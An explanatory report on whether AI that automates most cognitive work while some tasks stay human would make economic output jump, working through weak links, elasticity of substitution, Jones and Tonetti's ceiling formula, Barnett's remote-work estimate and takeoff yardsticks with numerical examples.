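# When AI automates most cognitive tasks but some work stays human: would the economy jump?

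## The question, and why tasks depend on one another

Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, has been one of the main sources of economic growth for at least two centuries, from the spinning jenny through steam engines and electric motors to computers. Artificial intelligence could bring an unusual case, in which machines take over most cognitive work within a few years, including drafting contracts, keeping accounts, writing software, reading scans and answering customers. People would still lift and wash patients, open up walls to reach pipes and pour concrete, and they would still have to answer for decisions to operate, lend or convict. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the beginnings of this split, with rapid gains on cognitive tasks and slower ones in robotics.

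In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes two possible futures. In one, vast numbers of AI agents invent better chips, robots and medicines, and growth climbs far above anything on record. In the other, AI is the latest in a line of technologies that includes electricity, the engine and the internet, all of which arrived during 150 years when American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. People who build AI tend to expect something like the first outcome, and economists something closer to the second. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of this disagreement to an idea economists call weak links, which is that the work machines cannot do may limit the value of the work they can.

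### Tasks, complements and substitutes

A *task* is a unit of work needed to make a good or service, which either people or machines can do. Mending a roof, for example, involves answering the call, pricing the job, ordering the tiles, laying them and sending the bill. If software does the rest but a roofer still lays the tiles, then tile-laying is a *lagging task*, one that still needs human labour after machines have taken over most others.

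Pricing roofs and laying tiles are *complements*, which means that doing more of one adds little without more of the other. A firm that can price a thousand roofs a day but mend only two can complete only two jobs a day. Tile-laying is its *bottleneck*, or weak link, meaning a task whose scarcity limits total output however abundant the other tasks become. *Substitutes* can replace one another. A firm can send its bills by post or by email, so if email becomes nearly free, it will email almost all of them and a shortage of postal workers will do it little harm.

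Machines and people can be substitutes within a task even though the tasks themselves are complements. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build both facts into one model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Either capital or labour can do any task, and a firm gives the task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and prices six roofs an hour, each roof costs $5 to price. A program that costs $10 an hour and prices five roofs an hour does it for $2 each, so the firm gives it the task even though it is slower. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the task is the same and the farm still needs it.

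### Baumol's two sectors

Puzzled by the rising bills of cities, schools and theatres, Baumol (1967) worked out the consequences of uneven progress long before anyone applied them to AI. His *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* split the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of work grows every year, and a stagnant one, where it hardly grows at all. He thought the difference came from the nature of the work. Buyers of an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours went into making it, so its maker can keep cutting them. But a teacher's time with a class is itself what the pupils get. Similarly, a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human labour to perform, and the audience would object to any attempt to use less.

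Wages in the two sectors have to rise roughly together, because otherwise workers would leave the stagnant one. In the progressive sector, higher output per hour offsets the higher wage, so the cost of each unit stays flat. The stagnant sector has no such offset. If wages rise 2% a year, the cost of a lesson or a concert also rises 2% a year and doubles in 35 years, even if the school and the orchestra are well run. Economists call this pattern *cost disease*, in which slowly improving activities take a growing share of spending as the others become relatively cheap.

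The effect on total output then depends on how buyers respond. If they keep dividing their money between the two sectors as before, they buy fewer stagnant goods relative to everything else, because those goods cost more each year, and some trades shrink to a luxury or vanish. Baumol's examples are fine handmade pottery and great houses with staff. If buyers instead insist on the old proportions of goods, such as the same number of lessons per air conditioner, workers have to move into the stagnant sector to maintain them. In Baumol's algebra, the growth rate of the whole economy then equals productivity growth in the progressive sector multiplied by the share of workers still employed there.

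Suppose productivity in the progressive sector grows 4% a year and each sector starts with half of the workers. The economy grows at 2% at first. After 50 years, the progressive sector employs 12% of workers and the economy grows at about 0.5%. After 100 years, the sector employs 2% of workers and the economy grows at less than 0.1%. Output never quite doubles, because the number of lessons could only double if every worker became a teacher, and the output of air conditioners grows in proportion to lessons.

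### One faulty part

Baumol wrote about whole industries. Much of the extension to tasks within a single product comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a quality between 0 and 1, the fraction of the product's full value that remains after that worker's task, and multiplies the qualities together. If ten workers each do one task at a quality of 0.9, the product keeps 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its full value.

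If machines do nine of the ten tasks perfectly, the product keeps 90% of its full value, and further progress on those nine adds nothing. The tenth worker's quality now matters more, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 5% of full value instead of about 2%. Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot make up for quality, so two mediocre chefs do not replace a good one. He wanted to explain why small differences in skill go with huge differences in income between countries, and machines play little part in his paper. The idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link then passed into growth economics, notably through *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, which treats inputs as complements in production but lets consumers swap freely among finished goods. How easily one thing can replace another may therefore differ between stages of the economy.

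### The production function

Baumol's two kinds of buyer, and everything between and beyond them, fit into one formula. Write Y for output, x₁, x₂ and so on for the quantity of each task, w₁, w₂ and so on for weights that add up to 1, and σ (sigma) for the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Then

Y = [ w₁·x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂·x₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … ]^(σ/(σ−1))

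The formula raises the quantity of each task to the power (σ−1)/σ, multiplies it by the task's weight, adds up the results, and raises the sum to the power σ/(σ−1). If every quantity starts at 1, a task's weight is also its *cost share*, the fraction of total spending that goes to it before automation. With an elasticity of σ, when the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. As σ approaches zero, the formula becomes a fixed recipe, as for the buyers who insisted on a fixed ratio of lessons to air conditioners.

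If two tasks have equal weight and each starts at one unit, output starts at 1. Machines then take over one task and multiply its quantity by 100, while the other stays at one unit. With σ = 0.5, the inner power (σ−1)/σ and the outer power are both −1, so the formula takes the reciprocal of a weighted sum of reciprocals. The automated task contributes 0.5/100 = 0.005 and the other contributes 0.5, so output is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. With σ = 2, the inner power is 1/2 and the outer power is 2, so the formula squares a weighted sum of square roots. The automated task contributes 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other contributes 0.5, so output is 5.5², or 30.25.

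| Quantity of the automated task | Output, σ = 0.5 | Spending on the automated task, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 | Spending on the automated task, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 3.2 | 4.3 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 10 | 30 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 0.1% | 32 | 266 | 97% |

With complements, the first tenfold gain in the automated task raises output by 82%, and the next hundredfold gain adds less than 10%. With substitutes, each further tenfold gain raises output by more than the last. The spending columns show why. At σ = 0.5, buyers will take a hundred times as much of the automated task as of the lagging one only if its relative price falls ten-thousandfold, so spending on it falls to a hundredth of spending on the other. This is Baumol's cost disease again. At σ = 2, a tenfold fall in relative price is enough, and the automated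 task ends up with nearly all the spending.

The example is artificial in two ways. It holds the lagging task at one unit, although people whom machines replaced in the other task could move to it and raise output further. Its values of σ are also illustrative. Economists have to estimate the true value, and they disagree about it for the tasks that AI affects.

Computing has behaved more like the left side of the table. Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but users are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In Jones's chart of American data from 1985 to 2025, information technology's share of value added stays below 5%, because its price fell about as fast as its use spread.

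### How the argument reached AI

Joseph Zeira applied the language of tasks to growth in a 1998 model, which *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) restates and then revises. Tasks in Zeira's model combine with σ equal to 1, the border between complements and substitutes. Automated tasks use capital, which the economy can accumulate by saving, and the remaining tasks use labour, which it cannot. If technology improves at the rate g and automated tasks make up a share α of all tasks by weight, long-run growth of output per person is g divided by (1 − α). With g at 1.33% a year, long-run growth is 2% a year if a third of tasks are automated and nearly 7% if 80% are.

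This result is hard to reconcile with history. Machines took over a great deal of work in the twentieth century, yet American growth and capital's share of income both stayed roughly level. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead set σ below 1. Further automation then has two opposite effects on capital's income. Capital earns income from more tasks, but automated products become cheaper and buyers spend a smaller share of their budgets on each.

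Near-complete automation and steady, unremarkable growth can go together. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100%. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off near a third. Workers still earn about two thirds even though they do a shrinking share of the tasks, because their work is scarce and all other production depends on it. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The simulation is not a forecast, because they chose the pace of automation by hand and say that economists know too little to derive it.

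### Three things that "discontinuity" can mean

An *economic discontinuity* is a rise in output much faster than the earlier trend. People who argue over whether AI would cause one often have different events in mind.

A sudden *level effect* is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its former rate. If output doubled against its old trend over five years and then went back to growing at 2% a year, growth during those five years would be about 17% a year. A single burst of automation usually produces a level effect when σ is below 1. Workers concentrate in fewer tasks, output rises, and the lagging tasks then determine the growth rate.

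A *growth effect* is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, and for a long time it can look smaller than a level effect. An economy that moves permanently from 2% to 5% growth is only 16% ahead of its old trend after five years, and it takes 24 years to overtake the economy that doubled its output and then went back to 2% growth. In Zeira's model a single burst of automation produces a growth effect, which is why the choice between σ = 1 and σ below 1 matters so much.

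Growth could also keep speeding up. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with machines that can do all the work, including building more machines, and that improve over time, so the stock of robots doubles in one year, triples in the next, and so on. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any moment, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Type II arises most readily when machines also take over research, so that new ideas help produce more ideas.

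Even Type I can begin slowly. If machines do every task, output is the capital stock multiplied by its productivity, A. Growth then equals the growth rate of A, plus the saving rate times A, minus the depreciation rate. If A starts at 0.4 and grows 2% a year, with a quarter of output saved and 5% of capital wearing out annually, growth starts at 7%, reaches 17% after 35 years and passes 30% after about 60. This path requires machines to do every task. When σ is below 1 and people still do some tasks, Aghion and colleagues find that labour, the scarce factor, limits growth again and growth does not explode.

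### The yardsticks

Tom Davidson's 2021 study of whether AI could transform the economy set the threshold for *explosive growth* at 30% a year for gross world product, the total output of all countries. At that rate the world economy doubles every 2.6 years. Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" similarly, as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace. Both thresholds measure only the speed of growth, so they don't distinguish a level effect from a growth effect, and a burst that ended within two years could still reach 30%.

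In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed a test based on world output for whether an AI "takeoff" is slow or fast. Takeoff is the passage of AI from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified it by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries and a fast one minutes to days. According to AI Impacts, a research project, Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy. The test depends only on the order of the doublings, not their cause, so a level effect that doubled output in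 twelve months, with no four-year doubling before it, would count as a fast takeoff even if growth immediately returned to 2%.

The test's result also depends on how tasks combine. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still hardly show up in output until just before it transformed the economy. One commenter, writing as the author of the test, replied with a calculation that treats AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Over the four years before that, the total rises from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output would bring this to a full doubling. Tripling is therefore on the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff.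 If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would be fast, because AI output would go from 0.125 to 1.25 in the year the total doubled, and the total would have risen by only about an eighth in the four years before.

Complementarity, by contrast, favors a slower takeoff, because AI that needs people and makes them more productive adds to output well before it could replace them. The same commenter thought that even modest complementarity would slow a takeoff considerably, yet had raised the odds of a fast one from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly because of borderline scenarios. Another commenter thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but would consider a slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about that.

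## How much output can rise while some tasks stay human

When tasks are complements, progress on some of them can lift total output only as far as a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti calculate the ceiling from two numbers, σ and the cost share s of the automated tasks. If those tasks become free and unlimited, and nothing else in the economy changes, output rises by the factor

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the automated tasks took half of all spending, for example, output would double at σ = 0.5 and rise by 35% at σ = 0.3. These figures assume that nothing else changes, and that assumption matters a lot. Output would rise further if either displaced workers found other work or investors built more equipment.

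### Deriving the ceiling

The formula follows from the production function with the tasks sorted into two groups, those that machines take over (a) and those that remain (r). Write p for the power (σ−1)/σ, which is negative whenever σ is below 1. Then output before automation satisfies

Y^p = wₐ·xₐ^p + wᵣ·xᵣ^p

Dividing both sides by Y^p leaves two terms on the right that add to 1. In a competitive market, where the price of each task equals what one more unit of it would add to output, these terms are the two groups' shares of total cost. The automated group's share is s, so the remaining group's term in the original equation, wᵣ·xᵣ^p, equals (1−s)·Y^p.

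As xₐ grows without limit, xₐ^p shrinks towards zero because p is negative, just as 1/x does, and the automated group drops out of the sum. The new output, Y′, then satisfies Y′^p = (1−s)·Y^p. Raising both sides to the power 1/p, which equals −σ/(1−σ), gives the factor above.

If σ is 1 or more, the first term does not shrink to zero, and an unlimited supply of even one task makes output infinite.

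Earlier papers stated similar results in terms of the fraction of tasks that machines do, which nobody can observe directly. Jones and Tonetti restate the result in terms of spending, which national accounts record.

### Software and cognitive labour

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they estimate is about 2% of American GDP, and then to all cognitive labour. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely with a computer, so s is one third.

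| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, s = 2% | +0.7% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive labour, s = 1/3 | +14% | +19% | +50% | +238% |

At their preferred σ of 0.3, they report an 18% gain from cognitive labour, though the formula gives 19%. When the share s is small, the gain is roughly s multiplied by σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5 that multiplier is 1, which is why Jones can tell an audience that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer, matching software's share of GDP. At σ = 0.75 the multiplier is 3.

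The 2% figure for software is probably too low. It comes from the output of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not programmers in other industries, such as those at banks and hospitals, whose work counts towards banking and health care. Even if including their work doubled the share to 4%, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be only about 4%.

For cognitive labour, the result depends heavily on the inputs, which have changed between versions of the argument. MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, an investment newsletter, quotes an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti that used σ = 0.5 and reported a 50% gain. The March 2026 version lowered σ to 0.3, which reduced the gain to 18%. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discussed a version with σ at 0.2.

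Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports another calculation, in which replacing all cognitive labour, now 50% of all inputs, raises GDP by 19%. That matches the formula at σ = 0.2; with the same share, the gain would be 35% at σ = 0.3 and 100% at σ = 0.5. The post describes its calculations as purely illustrative, but uses them to support the view that AI will affect growth only modestly for a decade or two.

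### Hulten's theorem

Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an economy with competitive markets, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For a task, the multiplier is its share of total costs. If tasks that make up a third of all costs become 3% more productive, output rises by about 1%, whatever the value of σ.

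Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of the effect of AI, which Jones and Tonetti cite, uses this rule. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving and arrived at less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

The rule is exact only for small changes, because a task's share of costs changes as its productivity grows. Suppose that tasks making up a third of all costs become a thousand times more productive. If their share stayed at a third, output would rise tenfold, or by 1,000^(1/3). At σ = 0.5, their share falls almost to zero as they become cheap, and output rises by a factor of only about 1.5.

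David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the theorem to large changes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). They added a second term to Hulten's rule, which accounts for the movement of cost shares. In the two-group economy above, with d for the change in the logarithm of productivity in one group, their extension takes the form

change in ln Y ≈ s·d + ½·s·(1−s)·((σ−1)/σ)·d²

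The first term is Hulten's rule. The second contains d squared, so when σ is below 1 it is negative whether productivity rises or falls. Complementarity therefore makes the gains from good shocks smaller and the losses from bad ones larger. If s is a third and σ is 0.5, doubling productivity raises output by 20%, compared with 26% under Hulten's rule. Halving productivity lowers output by 25%, compared with 21% under the rule.

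Doubling a factory's electricity supply would help it little, but halving it could stop most of its machines. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that effects of this kind, including Baumol's cost disease, reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by a cumulative 20 percentage points.

They also found that the size of the effect depends on how freely labour and capital can move between industries. The ceiling formula allows neither to move.

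### When workers and capital move

If AI took over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could do other work. Jones and Tonetti calculate their 18% figure by assuming that these people do nothing and that the stock of buildings, vehicles and machines stays the same. They present the calculation as a warm-up exercise, and their full model lets both labour and capital move. An example with round numbers, calculated for this report using their production function, shows how much these assumptions matter.

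This example divides the economy into three groups of tasks, each accounting for a third of all costs: cognitive labour, which AI takes over; the remaining labour, such as nursing and construction; and capital, meaning the work that existing buildings and equipment do. Each group starts at one unit. The elasticity of substitution between groups, σ, is 0.5, so output is 1 divided by the average of the three groups' reciprocals.

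Before automation, output is 1/(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 1. When AI makes cognitive work unlimited and nothing else changes, the first term drops to zero and output rises to 1/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.5, the most it can reach when s = 1/3.

Half of all workers did cognitive work. If they all join the remaining labour tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the quantity of that labour doubles. Its term in the denominator falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and output is 1/(1/6 + 1/3) = 2.0.

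Output has doubled with the same equipment, and the return on one more unit of capital is four times what it was. Investors therefore have reason to build until the return is back to normal, which happens when capital has grown as much as output. If both grow to Y times their original level, then 1/Y = 1/6 + 1/(3Y), so Y = 4.0.

At σ = 0.3 the steps are the same, but the inner power is −7/3 and the outer power is −3/7. Output rises to 1.19 if nothing moves. If the displaced workers move, the remaining labour's term becomes (1/3)·2^(−7/3), or 0.066, and output rises to (0.066 + 0.333)^(−3/7) = 1.48. Once capital has caught up, output is about 2.7.

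The gain has therefore risen from 19% to 170% without any change in σ or in what AI can do. Economists and AI optimists may disagree about the ceiling partly because one group is describing the economy before it adjusts and the other is describing it afterward.

The end point has a simple formula. Once capital has fully adjusted, it no longer affects the size of the gain, and output depends only on the fraction of labour costs that went to the automated work. With ℓ for that fraction, the factor is

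(1/(1−ℓ))^(1/(1−σ))

In the example, cognitive work accounted for a third of all costs but half of labour costs, so the factor is 2^2 = 4 at σ = 0.5 and 2^1.43 = 2.7 at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use the same term to explain how automation raises labour productivity by concentrating workers on fewer tasks.

### Automating 90% of tasks

The gap between the two calculations widens as a larger share of work is automated. In an economy that uses only labour, the formulas give these factors.

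| Share of costs automated | Workers fixed, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 | Workers fixed, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

If machines do 90% of tasks at no cost and the displaced workers stay idle, output rises to 10 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 2.7 times at σ = 0.3. If those workers all move to the remaining 10% of tasks, ten times as many people do that work and output rises another tenfold, to 100 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 27 times at σ = 0.3.

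Jones and Tonetti use the 95% case to illustrate a future in which machines never learn a few tasks, such as looking after a dementia patient overnight or running a kindergarten class. Output rises a great deal but stays finite, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

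Raising the share of tasks that are automated from 90% to 95% doubles output at σ = 0.5 even if workers stay in their original tasks, and quadruples it if they move to the tasks that remain human. Forecasts of output therefore depend heavily on how small the human share becomes. Bayesian Investor expects robots to be able to do nearly all economically important work by about 2030. In that case, human work would no longer limit output, and σ between human and automated tasks would hardly matter.

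### From a factor to a growth rate

The formulas give the size of the rise in output but not how long it takes. The table below shows the growth rates, on top of ordinary growth, if some of these factors are spread over different periods.

| Case | Factor | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive labour, nothing moves, σ = 0.3 | 1.19 | 19% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
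| Cognitive labour, nothing moves, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Cognitive labour, workers move, σ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 100% | 15% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Cognitive labour, workers and capital move, σ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 170% | 22% | 10% | 5.1% |
| Cognitive labour, workers and capital move, σ = 0.5 | 4.0 | 300% | 32% | 15% | 7.2% |
| 90% of an economy of labour alone, workers move, σ = 0.3 | 27 | 2,600% | 93% | 39% | 18% |
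| 90% of an economy of labour alone, workers move, σ = 0.5 | 100 | 9,900% | 151% | 58% | 26% |

Even the smallest gain in the table would be noticeable if it came quickly. An extra 1.8% a year for ten years would nearly double American growth. The draft that MBI Deep Dives quotes makes a similar point about the 50% gain, which it puts at around 5% a year over ten years. With compounding, it is closer to 4%.

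In most cases with cognitive labour alone, growth stays below 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, unless the whole change happens within a few years. The fourfold rise would pass that threshold if it took five years, but it is unlikely to happen that fast because the economy would also have to quadruple its capital.

Suppose people save a fifth of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. In the σ = 0.5 example, output doubles as soon as the displaced workers move, then takes about 19 years to climb from 2.0 to 3.0, halfway to its end point of 4.0. The high return on capital would encourage people to save more. If they saved two fifths of output, output would reach 3.0 in under six years and 4.0 in about fifteen. Their consumption would still be 50% higher than before AI, because output would already have doubled.

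### Epoch AI's estimate for remote work

In January 2025 Matthew Barnett made a similar calculation for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and reached much larger numbers. He asked what would happen if AI could do all remote work, meaning everything a person can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. To estimate how much work is remote, he had the language model GPT-4o label every task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It classed 34% of them as remote.

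Barnett then used a production function with two inputs, remote and non-remote labour. He multiplied remote labour by 100 to 1,000, which he thought tens of billions of digital workers in data centres could supply, and assumed that half of the displaced people would move to non-remote work. GDP roughly doubles at σ = 0.5 and grows more than tenfold at σ = 10. Spread over a decade, those gains mean annual growth of more than 7% and more than 25%, and Barnett considers the higher rate more likely. He takes σ = 10 from the range that pandemic data suggested to him and σ = 0.5 from studies of substitution between food and other goods.

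Barnett's lower estimate is consistent with the ceiling formula. If 34% of workers do remote work and half of them move to non-remote work, non-remote labour grows from 66% to 83% of the original workforce, a factor of 1.26. At σ = 0.5, free remote work raises output by a further factor of 1/0.66, or 1.52, for a total factor of 1.9. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the total is 1.5. He leaves capital out of his function, which amounts to assuming that it grows in step with output, so his numbers are comparable to the long-run results rather than to the 18%.

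At σ = 10, output has no ceiling, and how much it rises depends on how many digital workers the economy can run. With Barnett's assumptions, the formula gives a rise in output by a factor of about 31 if remote labour grows a hundredfold and about 300 if it grows a thousandfold. So the more easily AI work replaces human work, the more the forecast depends on chips, electricity and data centres.

The 34% is a share of tasks, but the formula uses a share of costs. An earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, which Barnett discusses, found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. If remote work pays better than other work, automating it frees a share of spending larger than its share of tasks. With Dingel and Neiman's figures in place of Barnett's, and half of the displaced workers moving, the factor at σ = 0.5 is 2.4 instead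 of 1.9.

### If AI work is not free

Every calculation so far except Barnett's treats automated work as free and unlimited. In practice it needs chips, electricity and buildings, and producing these uses some of the economy's output.

In the three-group example, suppose that AI does a unit of cognitive work for a tenth of what people used to charge, and that all the displaced workers have moved but capital has not yet grown. At σ = 0.5, output net of the cost of AI is 1.60 times its original level, compared with 2.0 times if AI were free. If AI costs a hundredth of what people charged, net output is 1.87 times its original level. At σ = 0.3, the figures are 1.34 and 1.45, compared with 1.48 if AI were free. The cost of AI therefore reduces the gain considerably at a tenth of the human cost, but much less at a hundredth.

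A shortage of computing power could delay the gain for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a simple model in which replacing an hour of human work takes a fixed amount of computing, which is much larger for physical work than for cognitive work. The title refers to Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easier to automate than tasks they find easy, such as walking. As computing power grows in the model, machines take over all cognitive work after about 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. Labour's share of income falls to about half after the first date and to zero after the second.

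Output would rise less if AI could only match the cognitive work people do now than if it could supply an unlimited amount. In the three-group example, if AI did exactly as much cognitive work as people used to do, and all those people moved to the remaining labour tasks, output would rise by 20% at σ = 0.5 and by 14% at σ = 0.3. The rest of the gain would require more computing power.

AI also needs capital that could have gone elsewhere. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde summarises a talk by Jones and Tonetti on how automation can spread capital thin. If machines take over more tasks while the total stock of capital stays the same, each task has less capital. A country that builds data centres instead of lorries and hospitals gets more cognitive work but less transport and health care. The effect fades as investors add to the total stock.

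The fourfold gain assumed that everything in the capital third of the economy could grow, but Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If a quarter of that third is land and other things in fixed supply, output rises in the long run by a factor of 3.0 instead of 4.0 at σ = 0.5, and by 2.0 instead of 2.7 at σ = 0.3.

### If displaced workers cannot do the remaining jobs

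An accountant who loses her job to AI would need training, and perhaps a licence, before she could work as an electrician or a nurse. Even then, she might never be as good as someone who had chosen the trade at eighteen. The three-group example can show how much this matters if we count a displaced worker who does half as much as an experienced one as half a worker.

| Displaced workers who move | Capital fixed, σ = 0.3 | Capital fixed, σ = 0.5 | Capital adjusts, σ = 0.3 | Capital adjusts, σ = 0.5 |
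|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.39 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| All | 1.48 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

While capital is fixed, the first workers to move add more than the later ones. At σ = 0.3, the first half raise output by 0.20 and the second half by 0.09, because there are soon too few tools and sites for all the builders. After capital has adjusted, each worker who moves adds the same amount. Whether people can change jobs therefore matters more in the long run than in the first few years.

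Higher pay would give displaced workers a reason to try moving into the remaining human work. Before anyone moves, the scarcity of labour in that work raises its pay by a factor of 2.25 at σ = 0.5 and 1.8 at σ = 0.3. Once everyone has moved but before capital has grown, pay is back at its original level at σ = 0.5 and 63% below it at σ = 0.3. Electricians and nurses might reasonably resist the newcomers, for example by asking for stricter licensing. After capital has caught up, pay is 4 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and 2.7 times at σ = 0.3, because labour again receives two thirds of a larger output.

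How hard it is for workers to move also depends on how remote tasks are spread among jobs. Barnett's classification counts 34% of tasks as remote, but the five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations. Most of the work that AI would take over is in jobs that also include in-person work. A nurse who no longer has to write up notes can spend the time with patients without retraining or changing employer. If Dingel and Neiman are closer to the truth, and more than a third of jobs are entirely remote, far more people would have to change occupation.

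Barnett suggests that the two studies differ because they address different questions. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs people could do at home during a pandemic, when customers and patients accepted a lower standard of service. For example, a doctor could hold an appointment by video, but an AI that could do everything the doctor does on the call still couldn't examine the patient's abdomen.

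Workers might also become more productive at the tasks they have left. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task uses either machines or people, so better machines don't make people faster at the tasks they still do. Coey objects that AI often helps people do a task rather than replacing them, and that companies would have strong incentives to develop inventions that ease the bottlenecks. A plumber might find a leak faster with a phone that interprets the sound of the pipes, even though she would still have to open the wall.

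Helping people do the lagging work faster raises output much more than further gains in the automated tasks. Once capital has adjusted in the three-group example, output is proportional to the amount of lagging work people do. If AI tools make people 25% faster at it, output rises by 25%, from 4.0 to 5.0 times its original level at σ = 0.5 and from 2.7 to 3.4 times at σ = 0.3.

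## How easily tasks replace one another

Free cognitive work might raise output by a fifth or multiply it many times over, depending mostly on σ, or how easily tasks replace one another. Nobody has measured σ between the tasks AI could take over and the tasks it would leave to people, because that would require data from an economy where AI already did most cognitive work. Economists instead borrow values of σ measured between other things that people have had longer to observe.

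| Pair compared | Estimates of σ |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour | mostly 0.3 to 0.7, with a few above 1 |
| Food and other goods | about 0.5 |
| AI hardware, and skilled workers with their equipment | about 0.9 |
| Computers, software and other intellectual property, against labour | above 1 |
| Graduates and other workers | 0.6 to 0.9 in one analysis, about 4 in its later version |
| Remote and in-person work in 2020 | about 13 |

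### Capital and labour

Economists have studied substitution between capital and labour far more than between any other pair of inputs. They look for places, industries or periods in which wages rose relative to the cost of machines and buildings, and measure how much more capital firms then used per worker. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond with 5% more capital per worker, σ is about 0.5.

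*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the value of 1 that most macroeconomic models assume for convenience. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, as we would expect if researchers kept adjusting their methods until they got a clearly positive result. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5.

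The average fell further, to 0.3, when Gechert and colleagues gave more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use firms' responses to the cost of capital as well as to wages. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.6. They accept that views of best practice are subjective, so a reader who doubts their choice of methods might prefer 0.5.

A more basic problem is that capital's share of income can change either because machines become cheaper or because engineers find new uses for them. Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved in 1978 that records of output, inputs and their prices over time are not enough to separate the two. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) therefore compares American factories in places with different wages. It uses wage differences that have little to do with technology, such as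 those that arise because workers like pleasant climates. It estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is between 0.3 and 0.5 for individual factories and between 0.5 and 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

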